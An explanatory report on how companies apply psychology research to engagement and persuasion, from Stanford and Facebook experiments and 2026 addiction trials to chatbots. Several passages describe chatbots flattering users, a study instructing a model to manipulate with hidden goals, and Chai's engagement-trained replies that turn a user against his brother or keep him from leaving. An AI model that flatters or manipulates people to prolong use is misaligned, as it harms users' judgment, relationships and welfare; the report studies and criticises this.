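# Commercial Use of Psychology Research for Engagement and Persuasion in AI Products

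## What engagement and persuasion mean, and how to judge whether a product acts against its user

Software companies use psychology research to get people to use a product more, and to get them to buy, click on or agree to something. Makers of websites, phone apps and social networks developed most of the methods, including running experiments on their own users. Companies that sell chatbots such as ChatGPT have since adopted many of these methods. Critics say the resulting products exploit their users. The usual reply is that people come back to what helps them, but a product can help its users and also exploit them.

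### The terms

Engagement is how much people use a product. Someone who opens a video app six times a day and watches for ninety minutes is highly engaged, whether or not they later think it was time well spent. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. If 100 people install a language-learning app on 1 March and 30 of them open it on 31 March, its thirty-day retention is 30%.

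Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, openly or covertly. A dentist who explains gum disease to get a patient to floss is persuading, and so is an advertiser. Manipulation is narrower. It influences people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, so that they choose what they would not choose if they understood how they were being influenced. For example, a father may guilt-trip his children into visiting at Christmas by sighing that he will be fine alone, when he has already accepted another invitation.

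Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. One influential view defines it as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, peer pressure and many guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Counting every appeal to emotion as manipulation would be too broad, since a graphic warning about smoking frightens people without obviously manipulating them. This report uses a definition close to the one the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, which covers both deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness. Under this definition, a chatbot app that openly begs a lonely user to stay may still be manipulating that user.

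A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. For example, a newspaper uses one if it accepts new subscriptions in two clicks but cancellations only by telephone on weekday mornings. The encyclopedia describes a closely related practice called "sludge", which means deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be so that fewer people take it.

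### Learning what moves people without knowing why

In an A/B test, a company randomly splits its users into groups and gives each group a different version of the product. Version A is usually the existing product, and version B contains one change. Each user gets the same version on every visit while the software logs clicks, purchases and return visits. The company then compares the groups on a measure it chose beforehand, such as the number of days each person was active. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck almost certainly comes from the change.

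Random assignment matters because ordinary usage data can mislead. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give an example in their textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more of these problems and also cancel less, not because crashes make people loyal.

The same chapter gives an example of how a company can profit from the method without first explaining why a change works. In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements by moving up the first line of text below. The idea sat in a queue for more than six months because nobody thought much of it. When a developer finally tried it, revenue rose so fast that an automatic alarm went off, as if there had been a billing error. The increase was real.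 It came to 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant damage to the measures Bing used for user experience.

Experts are poor at predicting which product changes will work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were supposed to improve. Companies compensate by running many experiments, and Bing runs over 10,000 a year. Psychology research may supply the ideas, but companies keep the ones that test well, and a design that exploits a weakness can test just as well as one that is useful. A company can therefore end up with a manipulative product without anyone there intending to build one.

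With chatbots, a company can also intervene through training and the system prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence: engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal replies, and then score replies that it writes itself. Training uses these scores, called reward signals, to make high-scoring replies more likely. Signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it, and the weight on each affects how the finished chatbot behaves. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the company to the model, which users usually do not see. It can set a tone, rule out a subject or have the model sell something. Rewriting it is much quicker than retraining, which is why OpenAI used it as a first remedy for the GPT-4o update that it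 withdrew in April 2025. Before a release, OpenAI also runs small A/B tests to compare users' ratings and patterns of use.

### Three measures of a user's interests

Whether a product acts against its user depends on what counts as the user's interest. One measure is what the user chooses or rates highly now. Another is what the user would choose if fully informed, including about how the product works and its likely effects on them. A third is how the user later fares in money, health and relationships, compared with using a different version of the product or not using it at all.

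Judging a product by the user's present choice, informed choice or later welfare can give three different answers. Suppose a man whose relationship has just ended opens a chatbot at eleven at night. It could talk with him sympathetically until two in the morning, talk for half an hour and wind down, or press him to ring his sister. Present choice favours the long conversation, which he would give five stars. Informed choice favours the half hour, which he would have picked had he known that the company tuned the chatbot to lengthen conversations and how tired he would be at work. He still would not have wanted software telling him to ring his sister. But if men in his position who get that push are less isolated a year later than those who don't, later welfare favours the push.

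In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study the gap between what people choose in the moment and what they prefer on reflection. They compare an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item tempts the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one automatically, whether or not the reflective self wants it. On average, a visit then contains 1/(1−q) items that the reflective self wanted, followed by p/(1−p) that it did not.

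To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each wanted item is worth 2 to the user, an unwanted item is worth nothing, and every item takes time that would have been worth 1 if spent elsewhere.

| Version of the product | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| More gripping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29, if the user came | −9, so the user stays away |
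| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 19 |

A visit of 19 items and a visit of 21 look almost the same in a company's logs, but the user gets nearly nothing from the shorter one and a great deal from the longer. The model also explains why some people use a platform heavily and then delete their accounts. As the content becomes more gripping, visits lengthen until the reflective self realises they are no longer worth it and stops going altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to make users happy, so in their model treating behaviour as preference causes the problem even without greed. The model is theoretical, so it shows that engagement and welfare can diverge but not how often they do.

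It also assumes that the reflective self holds the person's real preferences, which not everyone would accept. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) is a paper written as a conversation among people designing a technology product. One character, Randy, objects that it is disrespectful to suppose that users cannot choose the good life for themselves, and another says that people "don't want to live like saints". One remedy the characters discuss is to ask users now and then to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to be doing, and to track later regret as well.

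Of the three measures, informed choice seems the best test of whether a product acts against its user. It allows for people who want to spend an evening badly, but still counts deception against the product. It is also the hardest to observe, because studies mostly record present choices or later outcomes, and one has to infer the informed choice from those.

### Why companies watch use, and when that is enough

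Companies have an incentive to increase use because their revenue depends on it, directly where advertisers pay for attention and more loosely where users pay a flat subscription. Software records use automatically, but to measure benefit, a company would have to follow people for months, ask them about things they may not want to discuss, and compare them with similar people who had a different product.

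Bing again supplies the clearest case of engagement rising while a product serves its users worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Two of the measures Microsoft's executives cared most about improved, with searches per user rising by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Searches rose because people had to search again to find what they needed, and revenue rose because the advertisements had become more attractive relative to the results.

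*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models platforms that rank other people's posts, where creators compete for engagement and can raise it with tricks as well as with quality. If all users are alike and would get some value from content without tricks, creators add tricks until users gain nothing, and users would be better off with random recommendations. With two types of user, random recommendations can leave users either better or worse off.

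Kohavi and colleagues themselves make the counterargument that a product which fails its users loses them. They compare the gain from the bug to a shop raising its prices, which increases takings for a while before customers go elsewhere. Their solution was to split the number of searches into parts. Monthly searches equal the number of users, times sessions per user, times searches per session (a session ends after thirty minutes without activity). More searches per session may just mean that people are struggling, but more sessions per user suggests that they were satisfied enough to return, so Bing made sessions per user a key component of its measure of success. The company therefore had a commercial reason to reject the version that served people badly, without having to measure their welfare.

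The argument works well for search engines, because people can usually tell whether they found what they were looking for and can easily switch to a rival. It is weaker where users cannot judge what they are getting, as with flattering advice about a business plan, or where leaving is painful because they have grown attached. Sessions per user is also still a measure of use. In the model of the two selves, a company that tracked only how long people stayed would see good results until users quit.

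### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Public argument about manipulative chatbots often conflates five claims: that a model can manipulate people when told to, that it does so by default, that a product on sale does so, that the company intended it, and that users were harmed. Any of these can be true while another is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate axes.

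Capability is the easiest to establish, because researchers can instruct a model to manipulate and measure the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read one-sided information cards. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others talked to one that had the same kind of goal but was told only not to deceive. The researchers checked just the policy conversations for tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and found them in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not.

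The model behind the 8.8% figure still had a covert goal of changing the participant's mind, which an ordinary user's chatbot need not have, so the figure should not be quoted as the rate at which the model manipulates by default. Evidence about default behaviour has to come from ordinary requests, with no persuasive goal in the instructions.

A claim about a product on sale needs evidence from that product, with its own system prompt and its actual users, or at least testers who use it as a customer would. A bare model in a laboratory may behave quite differently. In 2026, Anthropic published figures from real users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The programmer Simon Willison quoted them on his blog. An automatic classifier found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, in 9% of conversations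 in which people sought personal guidance. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These are a company's measurements of its own product, and flattery is not always manipulation.

Judging intention requires different evidence, such as internal messages, the measures managers used to judge success, and what staff knew when they approved a release. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that intention can also be inferred from the product's purpose, or that one can ask instead whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law. Foreseeability matters here because A/B tests and reward signals can produce manipulation that nobody planned. A company that has seen the results and keeps the design is in a different position from one that never looked. Public statements of principle, such as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable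 and beneficial AI* of October 2026, are evidence of what a company says it wants from its models, but they do not settle what it rewards.

Harm is the hardest to show. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. On food supplements, the model that was not told to manipulate was less likely than the information cards to strengthen a view participants already leaned towards. Ethics also limits what such experiments can find, because researchers cannot set out to cause anyone serious harm. In the American policy study, the most a participant could give away was a $3 bonus. Showing that a product damaged people's finances, health or relationships requires following users over time and comparing them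 with a fair comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. Comparing heavy users with light ones is much cheaper, but it risks the same mistake as in the Office 365 crashes example, because people who use a chatbot for hours a day may have been lonelier or more troubled to begin with.

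## Persuasion research at Stanford and Facebook before chatbots

In the 1990s, psychologists at Stanford University tested whether a computer could flatter people. For *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer, which praised some of them and gave others plain feedback. Some of those who were praised knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. They still felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than the people who got plain feedback did. Their responses were much like those of people who believed the praise was sincere. The study was small, but Fogg continued to take what psychologists knew about how people influence each other and test whether a machine could do the same.

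Fogg founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998 to study how websites, phones and other software could change what people believe and do. Over the next decade the lab's work shifted from experiments towards a method that designers could use without training in psychology.

### The Fogg behaviour model

Fogg set out the method in *A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design* (2009). According to the model, a person does something only when motivation, ability and a prompt are present at the same moment. Motivation can come from pleasure or pain, hope or fear, and social acceptance or rejection. Ability means how easy the action is, which depends on the time, money, and physical and mental effort it takes, and on how far it departs from routine or social norms. A prompt is a cue to act now, such as a notification. Motivation and ability can make up for each other, so people will do hard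 things they badly want to do and easy things they hardly care about.

Suppose a language-learning app wants a user, Maria, to do a Spanish lesson every day. It reminds her at nine in the morning, when she is in a meeting, and each lesson takes fifteen minutes. Fogg advises checking the prompt first, then ability, then motivation. The designer therefore moves the reminder to half past five, when Maria is on the bus, then cuts the lesson to three minutes and keeps her logged in so that one tap starts it. If she still ignores the reminder, the designer can work on motivation, for instance by showing her a newspaper headline she can now read or by warning her that she is about to lose a twelve-day streak. Both might work, but the warning gets her to open the app whether or not she is learning any Spanish.

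The model is useful as a checklist but weak as a scientific theory. It has no units for motivation or ability, so if Maria does not open the app, one can always say afterwards that one or the other was too low. Smashing Magazine's *Combining UX Design And Psychology To Change User Behaviour* (2016) warned designers that all three components may not be enough, because a reward that motivates one group can put off another. Companies that ran A/B tests could still use the model for ideas.

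In 2007 Fogg and the investor Dave McClure taught a ten-week course in which students built apps for Facebook, which had recently opened its site to outside developers. The students released simple apps quickly, watched how many people used them and revised them. Miguel Helft described the course in *The Facebook Class Built Apps, and Fortunes* (*The New York Times*, 2011). One team's app, Send Hotness, let people send points to friends they found attractive and was soon earning $3,000 a day. By the end of the course the students' apps had millions of users. Fogg recalled a time "when you could walk in and collect gold". Dan Greenberg, a teaching assistant, later co-founded Sharethrough, an advertising company.

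Instagram's co-founder Mike Krieger also studied with Fogg, in an earlier course where he and a fellow student, Tristan Harris, designed Send the Sunshine, an app for sending pictures of good weather to friends in gloomy places. Harris later became one of the industry's best-known critics and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. The careers of former students show that Fogg's ideas reached the industry, but not that they changed Instagram.

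Fogg wrote about the ethics of this work from the beginning, and included a section on designers' responsibilities in a 1998 paper. In 1999 he edited a magazine issue in which Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed a golden rule that designers should never try to persuade users of anything they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. In his book *Persuasive Technology* (2003), Fogg warned that novelty can hide a program's persuasive purpose, that software can keep asking without tiring, and that it can play on people's emotions but has none for them to appeal to. In 2006 Fogg and some students made a video on the subject for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

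The lab, now called the Behavior Design Lab, points designers to this early work and tells them to help people do what they already want to do. This standard is reasonable and close to the test of informed choice, but it is easy to claim to meet, since almost any company can say that its users want to keep up with friends. The Facebook course also gave students quick, public feedback on how many users they had, but none on whether those users were better off.

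### The Hooked loop and unpredictable rewards

Nir Eyal, a former entrepreneur who had taught at Stanford, turned these ideas into a method for getting people to use a product repeatedly in *Hooked: How to Build Habit-Forming Products* (2014). The book describes a loop with four steps. A trigger, such as a notification, brings the user to the app. The user takes an easy action, which Eyal explains with Fogg's model. The action brings a variable reward, which the user cannot predict. The user then invests something, such as a photo or a new contact, which makes the app more valuable to them and sets up the next trigger. Someone who posts a holiday picture, for example, will later get notifications about comments on it. After enough rounds, a feeling such as boredom becomes the trigger, and the company no longer needs to send a notification.

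The idea of variable rewards comes from experiments on animals. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner trained hungry pigeons to peck a key for grain. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a bird got food after a set number of pecks, and it usually paused after each reward. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number changed unpredictably around an average, and the birds pecked fast with hardly a break. Slot machines similarly pay out after an unpredictable number of plays.

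The slot machine comparison fits some apps much better than others. If a slot machine pays out once in twenty pulls on average, pulling twice as often brings twice as many wins. An endless video feed is similar, because every swipe brings up another video and some turn out to be good. But someone who gets three messages a day will find the same three whether they check ten times or a hundred, only a little sooner. Checking messages is closer to what Skinner called a variable-interval schedule, on which pigeons peck steadily but more slowly than on a slot machine's schedule.

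There is less evidence from people than Eyal's confident recipe suggests. In *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (2021), Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. When likes came in at a higher rate, people tended to post again sooner, as a model of reward learning predicts. An online experiment with 176 participants supported the result. But the study tested how many likes people got, not how predictable they were, and unpredictable likes may have no extra effect. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, came closer to testing predictability. For two weeks, 237 people got notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. Those who got them in three daily batches felt more attentive and were in a better mood than those who got them as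 usual, while those who got none felt more anxious. But batching also reduces interruptions, so the benefit may not come from predictability.

Eyal gave designers an ethical test, which is to ask whether the product materially improves users' lives and whether they would use it themselves. Eyal calls a designer who can answer yes to both questions a facilitator, and one who can answer yes to neither a dealer. Eyal has also argued that most people who overuse their phones have habits they can change, and followed *Hooked* with *Indistractable* (2019), a book on how to change them. This argument is stronger for adults than for children. Lawmakers have since written rules on unpredictable rewards in chatbots.

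### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook's best-known psychology experiment was about mood. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported the effects of Facebook hiding some emotional posts from 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock did their part of the work at Cornell University.

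Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Facebook showed people fewer positive posts in one experiment and fewer negative posts in the other. Each time a user loaded the news feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For each experiment's control group, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts.

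People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning that the groups' averages differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. At that size, a random person from the group with fewer positive posts would have used fewer positive words than a random person from its control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kramer and colleagues argued that even effects this small mattered at Facebook's scale, where they could affect hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

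A change in words also doesn't prove a change in mood. The word list would count "not happy" as positive, and someone whose friends are posting bad news may hold back a cheerful update out of tact. The experiment does show that Facebook could change what people wrote, though only very slightly, by changing what they read.

The dispute was mostly about consent, because Facebook had not told anyone that they were in a study. The paper relied on the data use policy that every user accepts when opening an account. Kashmir Hill, a journalist at *Forbes*, then found that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell had not put the experiment through a full ethics review, on the grounds that Facebook had run it and the university's researchers had seen only the results. In an expression of concern, the journal, *Proceedings of the National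 Academy of Sciences*, noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

Defenders replied that Facebook's software already chose which posts to show every day, and that an experiment at least revealed the effects of that choice. Michelle Meyer and colleagues later showed in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019) that many people disapprove of randomly testing A against B even when they would accept either one for everybody. This finding weakens the complaint that experimenting is wrong in itself. It is a weaker defense of Facebook's experiment, since many users would probably also have objected to Facebook making everybody's feeds gloomier.

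In a public post after the outcry, Kramer wrote that the experiment was meant to test the common worry that friends' good news makes people feel left out. It also had a commercial motive, because Facebook was concerned that friends' negativity might drive people away from the site. The results were relevant to that concern, since people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words. Kramer also apologised for how the paper described the research, and wrote that its benefits may not have justified the anxiety it caused.

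### Matching advertisements to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, dealt more directly with selling. Facebook did not let advertisers target extraverts, but it let them target people who liked particular pages. The researchers had data from volunteers who had taken a personality test and shared their likes, so they could pick pages popular with extraverts or introverts and advertise to people who liked those pages.

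In one of their three experiments, a beauty retailer's advertisements reached about 3.1 million women. The version for extraverts urged them to dance as if nobody were watching, while the version for introverts said that beauty doesn't have to shout. Women were about one and a half times as likely to buy when the advertisement matched their presumed personality, but only 390 of them, about one in 8,000, bought anything. Matched advertisements also drew more clicks and installations in the other two experiments, which promoted a crossword app and a puzzle game.

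Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* (2018) that Facebook did not show the advertisements at random. Once an advertiser chooses an audience, Facebook's software looks for the people in it who seem most likely to respond to that advertisement. The extraverts who saw the party advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, perhaps by being keener shoppers, which would explain part of the difference in sales. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, because the software would have had to favour the matched advertisements in every experiment.

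The objection is sound because the experiments lacked random assignment. The matching may well have worked, but the reported 50% increase in purchases is not a reliable estimate of its effect. Eckles had worked at Facebook and edited a book on mobile persuasion with Fogg, which shows how small this field was.

The topic became notorious in 2018, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had bought data that a personality quiz harvested from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles, and had done so to target advertisements. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about how it protected their data (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). The judge then ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to pay $25 billion (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The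 case was about privacy and did not test whether Cambridge Analytica's advertisements changed anyone's vote.

### Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook

Companies publish only some of what they learn. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked internal research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta, which also owns Instagram, replied that for eleven of the twelve problems it had asked about, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both figures come from teenagers' own opinions of how Instagram affected them, which are weak evidence of its actual effects.

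Another internal study gave stronger evidence because it had people stop using the product. Jeff Horwitz described it for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), drawing on a filing by school districts suing the company. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then ended the project and attributed the results to negative media coverage of the company. One employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

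Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. Stone argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, so the study would not show the effect of Facebook itself. This is a real weakness, because participants know they have stopped using Facebook, and their expectations may affect how they say they feel. Still, the employees' messages suggest that some of Meta's researchers took the results seriously, and the flaw was a reason to run a better study.

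Outside researchers have run better studies, some of them with Meta's help. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott and many co-authors later worked with Meta on a larger experiment around the 2020 election, which found gains of 0.06 standard deviations for about 20,000 Facebook users and 0.04 for about 16,000 Instagram users. These results make Project Mercury's main result plausible, though the average benefit of quitting is small. They also show that Meta has not kept every unwelcome finding secret. The effects can be larger than average for a minority of users, and the lawsuits mostly concern that minority.

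### The trials of 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies, arguing that they designed their products to be addictive. The first trial of an individual's claim began in Los Angeles in January 2026. A young woman known as Kaley argued that using social media as a child had led to her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial. On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. Independent Tribune's *Social media on trial* gives the damages as $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July.

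A negligence verdict means that the companies failed to take reasonable care, whether or not they meant to harm anyone. The case concerned one woman's history, so the verdict is weak evidence of how often such products harm their users.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that a separate jury in New Mexico sided with the state against Meta over children's safety and set a $375 million penalty, which Meta also said it would appeal. MTSU, a Tennessee university that tracks free-speech cases, reported that the judge also ordered changes to the product, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots.

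Most of the other cases have ended in settlements. Breathitt County, a small school district in Kentucky, settled with all four companies in May, shortly before its trial. *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) criticised the district's settlement with Google for entrenching Google's products in its schools and freeing the company from responsibility for future harm. More than 1,600 districts have filed similar complaints. In July a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta days before trial, after the other three companies had settled.

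The largest settlement came in August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California. Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue. The states had accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children and of hiding the risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, listed the changes Meta promised for children: a hard cap on daily use, enforced pauses, limits on visible "like" counts and no push notifications during school hours. Several of these remove the prompts and social rewards that Fogg and Eyal had taught designers to add. The Associated Press reported that the agreement tied Meta's reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. This fits a common industry argument that a company that reduces engagement on its own loses users to its rivals.

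The most recent Los Angeles trial, brought by two teenagers, ended the same way. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that all four companies had settled on confidential terms by 2 November 2026. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, told Bansal that Snap had feared what its internal documents would reveal. That may be true, but a company facing thousands of similar cases also has reason to settle if it expects juries to dislike it.

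### How far business directed the research

Some psychologists think that business has captured part of their profession. In August 2018 about fifty of them signed a letter asking the American Psychological Association to condemn the use of psychology to keep children on screens, as Chavie Lieber described in *Vox*. The letter is not evidence of how many of their colleagues did such work. Companies' hiring of psychologists is more direct evidence of business influence on the profession. Kramer, who had a doctorate in social psychology, studied emotion in Facebook's users as an employee of the company, partly for its commercial reasons.

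The best evidence on industry ties in academic research comes from Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and related journals, and searched public records for each author's recent employment by, funding from or collaboration with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles themselves showed any. Of the articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

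A few people hold most of these ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of industry support. Those authors publish a lot in leading journals, and some also judge other people's work. Editors with ties handled about a third of the articles for which Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify an academic editor. After estimating the ties of anonymous reviewers too, they concluded that only about one article in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is less certain than the others because it relies on the small number of reviewers who let journals publish their names.

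A tie does not mean that a company influenced the results. The definition covers even a scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee, and some of the study's own authors disclose travel, funding or fees from technology companies. The subjects that tied researchers studied are more telling. These researchers were overrepresented in work on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users' behaviour, and underrepresented in work on how platforms themselves shape what happens. In research on mental health, where a company would seem to have most to hide, the share of tied articles was about as expected. The study also cannot show whether companies changed what scientists worked on or just supported those whose interests already suited them.

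Persuasion research also has a long record outside business. Skinner's work on pigeons predates the app stores by half a century. The National Science Foundation, a public agency, gave Fogg's lab a grant to study persuasion by mobile phone, and Fogg ran a conference on mobile health for several years. In a British trial called txt2stop, published in 2011, Caroline Free and colleagues sent 5,800 smokers either motivational text messages or messages unrelated to quitting. After six months, biochemical tests confirmed that 10.7% of the first group had stopped smoking, compared with 4.9% of the second. The motivational messages were prompts and encouragement of the kind Fogg recommends, and the smokers had signed up because they wanted to quit.

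Facebook has also used persuasion for public purposes. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, it showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who had already voted. Robert Bond and colleagues, including Kramer, estimated in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012) that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes. Facebook also learned from the experiment how well pictures of friends work as a prompt.

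Businesses seem to have directed how this psychology was used much more than how it was discovered. Companies took findings from university and public research, tested them on their own users and kept what raised the metrics they cared about. Where a company owned the data and paid the researchers, as with emotional contagion, it also had a large influence on what they studied.

Outsiders cannot measure how much say companies have over this research. Companies do not publish a list of the experiments they run, so nobody can tell whether Project Mercury was an exception or one of many studies Meta stopped. In court, lawyers present the documents that help their side, and when a case settles before trial, fewer witnesses explain those documents under oath. Funding records are also incomplete. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only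 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

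## Chai's chatbots, trained to keep people talking

Chai Research has published more than most companies about how it keeps people using its product. Its app, Chai, offers companion chatbots, which are sold as a friend, partner or character to have a relationship with. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how the company trained software to pick the replies most likely to keep a conversation going. They also released the data, about 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot was GPT-J, a free model that was small even then. Chai had trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull.

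### From a user's next message to a score

Chai first used people's behavior in the app to label the chatbot's replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. A stricter version required two more messages. A second kind of label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button that replaces it with a new one. The third came from star ratings, which the app requested for about 5% of replies. Most of these labels cost nothing to collect, whereas paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive.

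The company then trained a second, much smaller model, a reward model, to predict the labels. It took the last 256 tokens of a conversation (very roughly 200 words), ending with a possible reply, and estimated the probability that the user would keep talking. Training raised the estimate for replies that users had answered and lowered it for replies after which they had left.

Finally, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each user message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Suppose Tom writes late one evening that he has fallen out with his brother. The replies and scores below are invented, with three replies instead of four for brevity.

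| Candidate reply | Predicted chance that Tom answers |
|---|---|
| "That sounds hard. It may look smaller after some sleep." | 0.55 |
| "What did he say that hurt the most?" | 0.78 |
| "He has never respected you. I would never treat you like that." | 0.84 |

The app sends the third reply. With slightly different scores, it would have sent the second, a question a good friend might ask. The score depends only on how likely Tom is to write back, so a reply that turns him against his brother can score higher than one that helps him. The same score would favour a reply that keeps a user talking when they are saying goodbye, as some of Chai's characters do, and nobody at Chai has to write an instruction for either behaviour.

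### Longer conversations and more returning users

Chai tested its reward models on live users. Short A/B tests ran for twelve hours or more and compared the average number of messages a user sent per session. Chai then tested the most promising versions for thirty days on new users, in groups of at least 10,000. One of the thirty-day tests compared versions of a chatbot using three different reward models with the same chatbot using none.

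| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not replace the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If a hypothetical 10% of users had still been active on day thirty without a reward model, the best version would have kept about 13%. The margins of error on retention were around 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

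The largest gain in conversation length in the paper's tables is 51%, although the abstract says "up to 70%". The abstract also links the 70% figure to the 30% rise in retention, but the version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. The text still has "X%" in places where a number should be. The retention result comes from a large randomised test and is probably sound, but the 70% figure is less reliable.

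The table offers some support for a charitable reading. The reward model that prolonged conversations most had the least effect on whether people came back, while the one that avoided replies people wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations. The star ratings also fit this reading, since training a reward model to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, but training it to favor four-star replies made no clear difference. GPT-J often wrote poor replies, and much of the benefit may have come from discarding them, which users would surely have wanted.

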